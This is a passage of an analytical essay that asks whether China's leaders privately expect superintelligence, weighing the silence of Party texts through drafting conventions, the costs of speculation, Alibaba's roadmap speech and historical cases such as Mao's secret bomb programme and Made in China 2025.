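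The ratio also depends on the belief in question. The essay gives no date, so it bears more directly on whether leaders think AI could escape human control than on whether they expect superintelligence within ten years. An observer might reasonably use a ratio of 5 for the claim about control and 1.5 for the ten-year claim, which would raise the probability of the ten-year claim from 16% to only about 22%.

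People who think leaders do take superintelligence seriously can also make the mistake of treating related statements as independent evidence. Xi called in July for forestalling loss of control, the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website followed a week later, and Qing Yuan's essay appeared in November. The later authors knew what Xi had said and could treat it as permission, so the three are not separate signs of a change of mind. Only what the later authors added is new evidence, and they rank well below Xi.

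### Flyorov and the missing physics papers

Silence can sometimes be informative. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. After Germany invaded, Flyorov served in the air force but kept trying to follow uranium research. Articles on the subject had appeared regularly abroad before the war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, and he noticed that they had disappeared. He concluded that foreign governments had made the work secret because they were building an atomic bomb.

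In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history by David Holloway in The New York Review of Books in 1995, confirms that Flyorov was right about the United States. The silence was also deliberate. American physicists had withheld research during the war, and a 1946 statement called for its release (APS News, 2024).

The historians' conditions held unusually well. American physicists certainly knew about fission, and in normal times they would have published on it, because scientists compete to be first and prove it by publishing. Many of them worked in different laboratories, so they were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. Flyorov had read the earlier papers, so he also knew what level of publication was normal. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Flyorov's old supervisor Igor Kurchatov, later said that the lack of any American response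 to the discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that there was a bomb project. The remark is third-hand, from a book by Herbert York quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

Suppose, for illustration, that Flyorov began with a 20% chance that the Americans had a secret bomb project, and thought the papers would vanish 90% of the time if the project existed and 10% if it didn't. The missing papers would then have raised his estimate to 69%.

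His evidence may have been weaker than that. A wartime report in TIME describes "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and says that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. Physicists might also have dropped uranium for more urgent war work, as most of their Soviet colleagues had done. If censorship and other war work made the disappearance 30% likely without a bomb project, his estimate should have risen only to 43%, which would still have been a good reason to write a letter.

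It is less clear that the inference changed anything. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. In *David Holloway's Interview*, on the same museum's website, Holloway says that a spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 showing that a bomb was possible. Moscow did not act on it at first, partly because Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived, some of it about German work.

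Flyorov's reasoning also differed from the usual argument about China, which treats silence as a sign of disbelief. He inferred that something hidden existed because people had stopped talking about a subject. An analyst could reason the same way if the Politburo had discussed superintelligence every year until 2024 and then stopped. But the top texts have never discussed it, so their silence is no sign of a secret programme, and it is much weaker evidence of disbelief than the missing papers were of a bomb.

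### How often believers would stay silent

Everyone can agree that leaders who don't expect superintelligence would rarely mention it. People disagree about the chance that leaders who do expect it would keep it out of the top texts. For the silence to halve a 20% estimate that leaders expect superintelligence, that chance would have to be about 42% or lower. At 70%, the silence would barely change the estimate.

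The chance of silence also depends on what the leader believes. A leader who thought superintelligence possible someday would have almost no reason to mention it in a five-year plan. A leader who thought it would arrive by 2030 and decide who dominates the world would need to move huge amounts of money, chips and people. That would be harder to do without telling lower officials why, though he might tell them in documents that outsiders never see. Silence is therefore better evidence against the more extreme belief.

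Nobody can observe this chance directly, but there is indirect evidence in how the Party drafts its texts, what officials risk by speculating, and how often Beijing has planned for things without discussing them publicly.

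## How Party texts are drafted, and what the rules keep out

The Party has given an unusually full account of how it wrote one of its top texts, the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), which set the framework for the 15th Five-Year Plan. CSET describes the Recommendations as the Party's list of priorities, which the legislature turned into a more detailed outline in March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, says the outline's compilers followed the Recommendations, so the two texts are not independent evidence of what leaders believe.

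### Nine months, 218 changes

In January 2025 the Politburo decided that the Central Committee would discuss the plan that autumn, and the leadership set up a drafting group. Xi (2025) described the group's work to the Committee in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee*. He led the group, with Li Qiang, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies, so five of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee were formally in charge of the text. The group also included heads of ministries and local leaders.

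The group first met on February 11. The Central Committee sent six teams to 12 provincial-level regions and asked central departments to study 35 topics. Li Qiang held separate meetings with economists, scientists and grassroots representatives. Xinhua's *Key things to know about formulation of recommendations* (2025) reports that in April Xi visited an incubator for large AI models in Shanghai and chaired a meeting there about the plan.

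The public sent more than 3.11 million comments online, which officials condensed into about 1,500 suggestions. In August the draft went to regions, departments and selected Party members, and they sent back 2,112 more suggestions. The drafters made 218 changes based on 452 of these, an acceptance rate of 21.4% according to Qiushi's *Understanding the Major Points and Requirements of the Recommendations* (2026). The Standing Committee reviewed drafts three times and the Politburo twice. The Central Committee then suggested 176 further revisions at its October meeting and adopted the text on October 23.

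Xi and the official media give totals for the suggestions but don't describe the ones that were rejected. If the science ministry had proposed a sentence on superintelligence and the drafters had cut it, outsiders wouldn't know. Xi reported "unanimous agreement" among those consulted, but he was presenting the document for approval, so this is poor evidence that nobody objected.

The procedure dates back to at least the 1980s, when the political scientist Wu Guoguang took part in such work. According to Wang's summary of Wu's account, the leadership picks a drafting team and gives it directions, the team does research and writes, leaders and other interested parties ask for revisions, and the relevant body, usually the Politburo, approves the result. A Party congress report takes about a year, according to Snape, who worked on the English translation of the 2017 report. She notes that debate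 must now stay consistent with Xi's position. More rounds of comment are therefore unlikely to add a bold forecast unless Xi has already shown he would welcome it.

The writers often have to reconcile the views of leaders who disagree. In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, Zhao Shukai (2025) looks back on almost forty years in policy research and drafting, which he compares to dancing in shackles. He says some speeches and articles are compromises between sharply different views, and that a skilled drafter finds words all sides can accept. In 1980 his colleague Yang Kunchuan was the main drafter of a central document that limited household farming to a few backward areas. Yang wanted household farming allowed everywhere, and during the meeting he went from room to room in the leaders' hotel trying to persuade provincial Party secretaries. He still had to write what the leadership had decided.

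A forecast that only two of the seven Standing Committee members believed would probably be left out of the final text under this process. The absence of a forecast from a collective text is therefore better evidence that the leaders didn't share it than that no individual leader believed it. Xi is a partial exception because he headed the group and would have been hard to overrule.

### Remarks written before the meeting

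The Party publishes summaries of Politburo meetings but no transcripts. Michael Schoenhals, who interviewed former ghost-writers for *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), showed how thoroughly officials revise leaders' speeches before they appear in print. Some of the writing also happens before the leader speaks. In 2006 Zhao was the main lecturer at a Politburo study session and also had to draft the speech that the general secretary would give after it.

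If the same practice applied to the April 2025 study session on AI, Xi's remarks were largely ready before Zheng Nanning gave his lecture. The absence of AGI from those remarks would then be no evidence of whether the lecture had persuaded Xi.

That readout also left out technologies that everyone in the room must have known about. Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that it does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. She was struck by how closely it followed earlier official language, given how much the technology had changed. She suggests, among other explanations, that the leaders may not have wanted to focus on newer issues, at least publicly and perhaps in their own thinking too.

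The Chinese government was already regulating generative AI, so the Politburo plainly believed that it existed, yet the 2025 readout did not mention chatbots. The omission of anything else from the readout is therefore very weak evidence that the Politburo did not believe in it.

### Why drafters repeat approved wording

Party leaders use a *tifa*, or set phrase, to tell officials that they have settled a question. Wang explains that leaders claim these phrases are scientifically accurate, so rewording one means changing the judgement behind it. In 2013 the leadership announced a change in economic policy by changing the market's role in allocating resources from "basic" to "decisive", in a document that had taken about 200 days to draft. In 1986 a group planning political reform spent two days choosing the phrase that would sum up its work.

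The centre also corrects phrases it doesn't like. In the early 1950s some officials were using the slogan "technology leans to one side", meaning the Soviet side. The Central Committee told Party committees, ministries and newspapers to write instead "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union". China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* quotes Schoenhals, who called this regulation of language "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state".

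The approved phrases are therefore the obvious choice for somebody drafting a ministry's paper on AI. "Safe, reliable and controllable" was available in 2018, and Xi used it again in 2025. Superintelligence has no *tifa*, and an official who invented one could seem to be making policy without authority, since Wang notes that slogans from outside the leadership may look like a challenge to it. Chinese drafters have had another reason to avoid 超级智能 (superintelligence) since Trump's order of September 2026, which made it another government's formula.

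But new language does enter Party texts, sometimes from fairly low levels. Xi's goal of a "world-class military" was announced in early 2016 and was in the congress report by 2017. Wang thinks it very likely grew out of work by air force theorists, who had been writing about a "world-class air force" for several years. According to The China Story's *The Language of Discipline*, provincial leaders were pledging in January 2016 to safeguard Xi "as the core", a phrase that became official that October. General AI followed a similar route from scientists and city governments into the five-year plan, so the rules don't prevent an ambitious idea about AI from moving up.

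### From a provincial tour to the work report

Xi first used the phrase "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in September 2023, on a tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. It means, roughly, growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from more labour and capital. The leadership's annual economic conference took up the phrase in December, and Xi explained it to a Politburo study session on January 31, 2024. On March 5, six months after Xi first used it, Premier Li Qiang placed it in the first of the year's main tasks in the government work report, making it national policy.

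Other formulas have taken far longer. At the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping broke publicly with Mao's judgement that the world was in an age of "war and revolution". According to Wang, leaders were still arguing about the replacement, that "peace and development" were the theme of the times, so it did not enter a congress report until 1987.

How quickly a phrase enters Party texts depends mostly on whether the top leader wants it and whether his colleagues resist. The rules stop a deputy minister from putting superintelligence on the national agenda, but Xi could have used a speech to introduce a phrase about machines that exceed human ability, and he has had more than three years since ChatGPT to do so.

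He might still have a practical reason to hold back. A phrase in a top text is an instruction, and officials may carry it out too enthusiastically. By October 2025 the phrase "new quality productive forces" came with the qualification "in line with local conditions". Xi told the Central Committee that the qualification was there to stop people "rushing headlong into new initiatives". Local governments had already done something similar with AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection on the five-year plan that they had raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid. The plan now calls for "orderly construction".

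A call to prepare for superintelligence could set off another wave of this, with dozens of cities opening superintelligence parks. A leader who expected superintelligence might therefore prefer to tell a few ministries and companies in private. This is a plausible reason for the texts not to call for building superintelligence, but a much weaker reason for them not to warn about it.

### AI as a tool of production

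The phrase "productive forces" also had an advantage over "superintelligence" because it was already part of Marxist theory. The theory explains history largely through how people produce things, and machines have a clear place in it as tools that people make and use. In *Red Flag Manuscript*, Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, writes that tools of production are the objective measure of how far the productive forces have developed, and that AI is ultimately a new tool of this kind.

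Yang wants readers to stop treating AI as a 类主体, a "quasi-subject" with something like a will of its own. He warns that confusion about this, including panic over machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. In his view, anyone who predicts a takeover by machine minds has misunderstood what a machine is. A drafter who agrees has a reason to leave that prediction out of Party texts, however fast AI improves.

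The doctrine conflicts with the idea that AI might pursue its own goals, but it leaves room for AI that is cleverer than people. Yang says that AI already far exceeds people at recognizing patterns, and he describes machines changing from passive tools into agents that perceive, decide and cooperate. He denies that they have consciousness, moral responsibility or values of their own. But superintelligence is a matter of ability, and a machine could design better drugs and chips than any human team without being conscious. A planner could still call such a machine an extremely powerful tool.

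Party journals have published on the subject despite that conflict. The editors of *Red Flag Manuscript* ran Yang's piece as one of three by scholars writing from different angles, for readers' reference. In the next piece, Wang Xiaowei quotes Marx's description of machines as organs of the human brain made by the human hand, but still argues that AI is changing humanity's basic situation and is more than an ordinary technical upgrade. By November 2026, Qing Yuan was warning in the more authoritative *Qiushi* that AI might develop goals people had not intended. The doctrine clearly leads writers to favor the word "tool", but the Party's editors allow exceptions.

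The doctrine also complicates the claim that silence shows little about belief. If leaders privately expect superintelligence but avoid mentioning it because it sounds un-Marxist, the doctrine hides their expectation. But if they sincerely think of AI as a tool because they have spent their careers working with these ideas, the doctrine has helped prevent that expectation from forming, and their silence accurately reflects what they believe. The texts look the same either way, so the doctrine doesn't by itself support either reading.

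### Technologies that don't work yet

The five-year plan includes speculative technologies, so planners can't be leaving superintelligence out because they avoid such technologies altogether. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's collection that the plan puts embodied intelligence on the same level as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G mobile networks and nuclear fusion. Fusion power and useful large-scale quantum computing are still research goals.

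The plan treats these technologies as future industries. The support Triolo lists includes demonstration programmes, testing bases, proof-of-concept centres and ways to share investors' risk. These methods suit technologies that might fail, so the plan can include a technology even if its success is uncertain.

Officials can check progress on fusion long before anybody sells the power, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure progress toward superintelligence. Qiushi illustrated its article on the Recommendations with a photograph of the BEST fusion experiment in Hefei, where workers had installed the first key component on October 1, 2025. A minister can ask whether the next component arrived on time. Engineers can also test a brain implant in patients or count the errors in a quantum computer.

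General AI (通用人工智能) also lacks a measurable task, but it is in the plan. The planners told people to explore pathways toward it, without setting a target or a date. They could have used the same verb for superintelligence, or asked researchers to study its risks. The lack of a measurable task explains quite well why a plan would set no date, but not why it would leave out the term "superintelligence" altogether.

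The lack of a responsible ministry does not explain much either. The industry and science ministries have both backed work on general AI, and leaders give ministries new responsibilities when they decide that something matters. No ministry is publicly responsible for superintelligence, but that may be a result of the leaders' lack of interest rather than a separate reason for their silence.

| Technology | Place in the 2026 plan | Can officials check progress early? | Does it fit the tool doctrine? |
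|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fusion | Future industry | Yes, as parts of a reactor go in | Yes |
| Quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces | Future industries | Yes, through laboratory results and trials | Yes |
| General AI | Something to explore | Only roughly | Yes, if people stay in charge |
| Superintelligence | None | Only roughly | Yes as a tool, no if it sets its own goals |

The last two columns are rough judgements, but they make it hard to find a drafting rule that allows general AI and excludes superintelligence. The clearest difference between the two is that scientists, local governments and the Politburo had already backed general AI.

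A technology's prominence can also change from one plan to the next. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the same collection that commercial spaceflight had a single passing mention in the previous plan and is now one of ten new industries. Ambitious technologies may usually first appear in a plan as a brief mention, and superintelligence has not yet had one.

The plan also reflects regulators' habit of letting a technology develop and stepping in when concrete risks appear, which Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, calls "trigger-based regulation". Officials who work this way have little reason to write about a danger that might emerge in 2033, even if they think it likely. But Xi has also called for monitoring and early warning of AI risks, so this habit can't fully explain the silence.

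### A missing word and a missing expectation

The drafting conventions explain well why the word "superintelligence" is missing from top Party texts. No approved phrase contains it, officials have good reasons not to coin one, and readouts omit even familiar technical terms. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders who expected superintelligence within ten years would keep the word out of these texts 90% of the time, and leaders who didn't would keep it out 95% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that leaders expect superintelligence within ten years should lower that estimate only to about 19% after finding the word absent.

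A missing *expectation* is harder to explain, because leaders can describe the future without new vocabulary, and Party texts regularly do. "Peace and development" was a judgement about whether the world was heading for war, and the Recommendations have a passage on the conditions China will face up to 2030. In his explanation, Xi predicted a notable rise in "uncertainties and unforeseen factors" over those five years. He or his colleagues could have added, in words any Party official would recognize, that AI might soon do most intellectual work better than people.

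They wrote instead about a China whose income per head in 2035 would match that of a mid-level developed country. That is a strange benchmark for people who expect superintelligence before then, since it could make the economy enormously richer or leave nobody in a position to measure it. If believing leaders would leave the expectation itself out of the texts 60% of the time, with the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate falls from 20% to about 14%. (This replaces the 19% figure and should not be added to it, because both describe the same texts.)

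The benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The modernization goal for 2035 comes from Party congresses that met before ChatGPT was released, and the drafters in 2025 were writing a plan to reach that goal. A five-year plan is not where the Party would abandon a goal set by a congress. The first text with the authority to revise the Party's picture of 2035 in light of the AI boom will be the 2027 congress report. Leaders often air their ideas before a congress. Snape notes that Jiang Zemin gave his longest account of his "Three Represents" theory in July 2001, more than a year before it entered the 2002 report. Xi's remarks about thinking machines and loss of control, in July 2026, came about as long before the next congress.

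## What a speculative claim costs a Chinese official

A leader or drafter who privately expected superintelligence might still decide that saying so was too risky. He could be proved wrong in public, set off a wave of wasteful projects, frighten workers, or give the US government a reason to tighten its controls on chips. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others, and Chinese leaders have taken similar risks with other technologies.

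### Being wrong in the leader's name

Official media credit Xi personally with the state's grandest projects. One is Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing that the leadership announced in April 2017. In a July 2025 feature, Xinhua (2025) said that Xi had personally decided on, arranged and pushed forward the city as a plan for the next thousand years. That credit would make it hard to blame a lower-ranking official if Xiong'an failed.

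Xi would be personally identified with a forecast he endorsed, as he is with the new city of Xiong'an, and a forecast with a date would be harder to defend. The government can keep building Xiong'an for decades and call it a success at any stage. If Xi told the Central Committee that machines would outthink people by 2032, people could tell in 2033 whether he had been right.

Xinhua's praise shows how closely the media tie projects to Xi, but not that a failed forecast has ever hurt a Chinese leader. Being wrong may even be less risky in China than elsewhere. In *Topology of "China AI"*, an interview in the technology writer Afra Wang's newsletter, an anonymous engineer at a big Chinese company says the country's eminent AI scientists live in "comfort bubbles", where companies won't challenge them and local governments treat them as dignitaries. Xi is even better protected, so the danger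 to him would come from colleagues who remember a failed forecast, and outsiders can't observe that.

Xiong'an also shows that Xi is willing to publicly back a very ambitious project. This risk applies mainly to predictions with dates, since nothing could disprove a statement that AI *might* one day surpass people.

### Provinces that all build the same thing

The week Xinhua's feature appeared, Xi told a conference on urban development that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. *People's Daily* put the remark on its front page. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) called such bluntness unusual, because state media typically publish his more formal comments. In the more formal version of the speech that *Qiushi*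 printed the following January, Xi tells cities not to compete by copying one another, but he doesn't mention AI or computing power. Anyone who read only this more authoritative text would have missed his complaint about them.

Provincial officials took these priorities from the central leadership. Three months earlier, at the Politburo's study session on AI, Xi himself had called for "overall plans to advance the construction of computing power", in the translation by CSET (2025). He wanted coordination, but local governments rushed to invest. Analysts cited by Chinascope said a call from the central government had prompted the investment. Provinces can far overshoot national targets. In energy storage, according to an industry group, 26 provinces set targets for 2025 that together came to more than double the national one.

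The economists Sheng, Wang and Long (2026), in *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*, report that by November 2024 China had almost 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. By one estimate, the centres use only 30% of their capacity on average. Many local governments hoped that AI infrastructure would replace property as a source of growth, although a centre with 1,000 AI chips needs only a few dozen people to run it. The economists partly blame the habit of treating a large number of projects as proof that an official is doing well.

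Humanoid robots followed a similar course. In October 2025 the Party's guidelines for the new five-year plan listed them among six new drivers of growth. On November 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned of a bubble. More than 150 companies were making very similar robots, and the agency feared that they would flood the market and squeeze out real research. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called the warning a rare official expression of concern. The guidelines can't have caused the whole boom, because investors had been excited since the start of the year, when robots made by Unitree danced on the national New Year broadcast.

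Over-investment is the best documented of the four costs, but it has not stopped leaders from promoting either technology. At the same briefing, the planning agency promised to speed up robot research and build more testing facilities. In August 2026 the agency warned against another "herd-like rush" into robotics while announcing further support, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reported that broader warnings about technology investment continued that autumn. In November a senior financial regulator, Xiao Yuanqi, complained that global AI investment was "overly concentrated" and was raising borrowing costs for traditional industries, according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026).

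The top Party texts kept mentioning AI and robots throughout. Fear of another rush may therefore explain why their wording about general AI is cautious, but not why they never mention what might come after it.

### Fear about jobs

A leader who announced that superintelligence was coming would be telling office workers and students that employers might soon not need them. Some are already uneasy. On the "Way to AGI" community site, Qian found former graphic designers, visual editors and estate agents looking for teammates for AI contests. China's weak economy had hurt all three occupations, which are also exposed to AI.

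Job losses are not a forbidden subject, however. Chan mentions a *Qiushi* article on AI's effect on employment and how to deal with it. Sheng and colleagues cite a 2023 World Economic Forum forecast that technology would eliminate 83 million jobs worldwide and create 69 million by 2027. They recommend that the government monitor employment and retrain workers in the occupations most at risk, such as customer service, copywriting and data analysis.

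Retraining workers is a sensible policy as long as people remain better than machines at something. It would not work against superintelligence, and officials may prefer not to raise a problem they can't solve. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it has kept leaders quiet, and Xi did raise a worrying prospect in public when he called for forestalling loss of control.

### Giving Washington an argument

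According to Chan, people in Washington, including key Biden administration officials, came to think about AGI much as an earlier generation had thought about the atomic bomb. That view later became a key rationale for American export controls on advanced AI chips. A Chinese leader who declared superintelligence a national goal would strengthen the case for tighter controls while China still wanted the chips. Beijing has gone quiet about other industrial programmes after foreign criticism.

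Keeping quiet about AGI has not protected China much, though, since the Americans imposed the controls even though Xi had never said he wanted to build it first. DigiChina's *Forum* on his July 2026 speech in Shanghai notes that by then the two governments were exchanging cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models and American labs were warning about China's rise in AI. Publicly declaring a goal of building AGI first could still have made matters worse, whereas a public warning about superintelligence would be much less likely to do so and might even help China look responsible.

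### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Company heads face few of these risks, and the boldest of them, Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu, has publicly described a route to superintelligence. On September 24, 2025, he gave a 23-minute keynote titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou. Wu co-founded Alibaba and rarely speaks in public. *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column by Afra for ChinaTalk, gives the whole speech in English.

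Wu began by saying that the Industrial Revolution had magnified human strength, that computers had expanded people's ability to process information, and that AI would go beyond anything people could imagine. In three years, he said, models had risen from the level of a high-school student to that of someone with a PhD. He said AGI now seemed certain and would free people from as much as 80% of routine tasks. Superintelligence would come next and produce "super-scientists" able to cure diseases, invent materials and help people travel between the stars.

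Wu divided the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, models learn from humans by training on the text that people have put online. In the second, they assist humans by using tools and writing software to carry out complicated tasks. In the third, they surpass humans, which requires two breakthroughs. AI has to receive raw data directly from the physical world, because its current data is mostly people's second-hand summaries. It also has to learn from its own experience by retraining itself and improving its own design. Wu gave the example of a carmaker that plans next year's model through customer surveys and meetings. He thought a superintelligence with all the data about cars could design something far better. He said early forms of superintelligence would emerge from millions of small corrections that AI made to itself.

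The rest of the speech was about Alibaba's business. Wu said that large models would become the operating system of computing, that people would program them in ordinary language, and that the world would need enormous data centres to run them. Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan over three years to build some of these data centres and would sell access to them. Wu gave no year for AGI or superintelligence and did not discuss whether AI might escape human control.

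Alibaba's shares soared after Wu's speech. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* called Alibaba the first established Chinese technology giant to speak explicitly of both AGI and superintelligence. In interviews with NBC, Irene Zhang, an editor at ChinaTalk, said that Wu's vision rested directly on Alibaba's business model, and Matt Sheehan said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Afra took the speech more seriously, as a sign that big Chinese companies were starting to set out grand visions of their own. ChinaTalk's introduction to the column grants that Wu seemed sincere, but suggests that the rise in the share price explains more than his sincerity does.

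Wu evidently didn't get into trouble. Six weeks later he described the same progression to superintelligence at the state-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. Other founders have prospered too. Yan Junjie of the AI company MiniMax has explained his route to AGI on a podcast, and Chan notes that he was also invited to a meeting with Premier Li Qiang.

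This freedom has limits. In 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticized China's regulatory system shortly before the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The authorities cancelled the offering, and Afra writes that many founders feared saying the wrong thing in the years that followed. Wu's prediction about machines, however, did not challenge regulators as Ma had. The anonymous engineer in Afra's interview also says that DeepSeek needs approval from Hangzhou's Party propaganda officials for its outside communications. If he is right, local officials at least tolerate the AGI talk of DeepSeek's founder.

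Company heads also gain from talking about AGI. Afra suspects that Chinese founders usually do it for prestige and government subsidies. A vice minister has no company that would benefit, and if he gave Wu's speech, people might take it for a change of policy. Censors clearly allow the word, but it could still be risky for an official to use it.

### What silence would cost

Silence would also do harm if leaders expected a sudden change. Local officials are deciding now which power stations to build, what universities should teach and how much to borrow. A leader who thought AI would take over most intellectual work by 2032, and didn't tell them, would let them waste years preparing for the wrong economy. The Party's way of governing makes this worse. The engineer in Afra's interview, citing a former mayor, describes it as concentrating all officials and resources on a goal once the leaders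 have made it clear, so leaders who won't name the goal give up much of their power to mobilize officials.

The Chinese government has accepted most of these risks before. In 2017, the State Council published a target of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, even though this set a deadline China could miss, gave provinces a goal to chase and gave foreign governments a reason to worry. That is a good reason to doubt that caution alone would keep leaders quiet if they were convinced that superintelligence was close.

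A target is safer than a forecast, though, because officials can work toward it and help decide whether they have met it. "Main centre" has no agreed measure, so the government could plausibly declare success in 2030. But whether AI surpasses people by then depends partly on American companies.

The risks therefore strongly discourage a dated public forecast and somewhat less strongly discourage a national goal, but they give leaders little reason to avoid an undated warning. Qing Yuan's essay had no date, no official's name and nothing for provinces to build, so it carried about as little risk as a public statement on the subject could. Its caution is not a sign of hidden belief. Leaders who expected superintelligence and wanted to prepare the public might well begin with such an essay, but a journal could print it with just as little risk under leaders who had no firm view.

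### Published texts and internal ones

Some of the costs would disappear if leaders kept the discussion private. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Cost | Published text | Internal circular to provinces | Paper for a few top leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed forecast | High if it has a date | Moderate | Low for Xi, higher for the adviser who wrote it |
| Over-investment | High for a goal, low for a warning | High for a goal, low for a warning | Low |
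| Fear about jobs | Moderate | Only if it leaks | Only if it leaks |
| Foreign reaction | High for a goal, low for a warning | Only if it leaks | Only if it leaks |

A secret circular could still set off a building rush, because the provincial officials who read it also approve the projects. Only a paper for a handful of leaders avoids nearly all these problems. If Xi and his colleagues expect superintelligence, such papers should discuss it much more frankly than the five-year plan does. Finding no mention of it in those papers would be far better evidence that the leaders don't expect it than its absence from the plan is.

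Outsiders can't read those papers, but any large-scale preparation would also have to involve power companies, chipmakers, the armed forces and provincial governments, and each additional group would make it harder to keep secret.

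## Whether Beijing's public words have matched its private plans

Outsiders have sometimes learned, through a leak or decades later, what Chinese leaders were doing behind their public statements. Three cases bear on AI: the atomic bomb, an industrial plan named Made in China 2025, and the Thousand Talents programme, which recruited scientists from abroad. In each, Beijing was doing more than it acknowledged in its central texts. But people remember these cases for that reason, while cases where the Politburo didn't mention a project because it had never considered it go unrecorded. The three cases therefore can't show how often leaders omit a subject from official texts to conceal their plans.

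### Mao's paper tiger

In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger". *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the remark to his belief that people, not weapons, would decide a future war. He also didn't want American threats to frighten the Party's rank and file. Afterward, the head of the Party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists, especially experts on rockets and nuclear energy.

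When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited China in October 1954, Mao asked him for help with a nuclear programme. Khrushchev, taken aback, said that China already had Soviet protection and should spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor. On January 15, 1955, after prospectors had found uranium in two provinces, Mao and other leaders heard reports from the minister of geology, his deputy and a physicist. "Sooner or later, we have to pay attention to it", Mao told them. The meeting approved a weapons programme code-named 02, and a month later the defence minister gave Mao a formal plan.

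Public statements that winter were about peaceful atomic energy. Two days after the secret meeting, the Soviet government announced nuclear aid to China for peaceful uses, and on January 31 China's State Council passed a resolution supporting the offer. In December seven Soviet scientists lectured on peaceful uses to 1,400 senior Chinese officials. The aid included a reactor and training for physicists, so the announcements were true but incomplete. Shen and Xia find that Mao intended from the outset to use the aid as the foundation for a bomb.

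China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. In a statement that day (Wilson Center, 1964, in translation), the government insisted that it still considered the bomb a paper tiger.

Mao may well have meant his slogan. According to UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964), he reportedly told a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 that atomic bombs could not kill all of China's people, which he had never said publicly. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that a nation that doesn't want to be intimidated has to have the bomb. Both remarks are second-hand, but they are compatible. A leader can think the bomb won't decide a war and still want it so that nobody can threaten him with theirs. The slogan was therefore a poor guide to Mao's plans, though it may have reflected his opinion of the weapon fairly well. Xi's comparison of AI with the steam engine could likewise be sincere and still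 reveal little about what he is funding.

Mao's secret bomb program is only a loose parallel for superintelligence. Mao knew the bomb worked because it had destroyed two cities, whereas a leader who expects superintelligence is making a forecast. Mao also often belittled the bomb in public while hiding his plan to build one, but today's top Party texts don't mention superintelligence at all. Secrecy would also be harder now because private companies do much of China's frontier AI research and publish many of their models.

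Even in 1954, China did not keep its nuclear plans completely secret. On October 23, soon after Khrushchev's visit, Mao told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had "just started scientific research" on the bomb, almost three months before the meeting that approved the programme.

### Made in China 2025

In May 2015 Premier Li Keqiang launched Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing. By the end of 2017 Xinhua and *People's Daily* had mentioned it in more than 1,400 articles. The US Trade Representative's March 2018 report, which effectively began the trade war, referred to the plan 116 times.

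In *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, a study for the research group MacroPolo, Eliot Chen counted articles about the plan and found that they almost stopped on May 17, 2018, with only about 40 appearing over the following year. In June someone leaked an official directive telling the media not to report on the plan, which confirmed that the Party's propaganda department had already issued such an order.

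The government's own texts changed as well. Li had featured the plan in his work report three years running, but in March 2019 he left it out and promised to promote advanced manufacturing instead, according to China-US Focus' *Beijing Drops Contentious ‘Made in China 2025’ Slogan, but Policy Remains* (2019). He still listed many of the same kinds of industry. Meng (2019) reported in *Beijing vows to upgrade country’s manufacturing in ‘two sessions’ conference* that the science and technology budget rose by 13.4% that year. MERICS's *Evolving Made in China 2025* adds that officials also largely dropped the phrase "self-sufficiency rate", which foreigners took as a sign that China meant to replace their products.

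Eliot Chen calls the change a "concession in perception". He checked two related phrases and found that official media used "indigenous innovation" about as often as before and "core technology" somewhat more often. The plan's name began to reappear in May 2019, after another round of trade talks collapsed.

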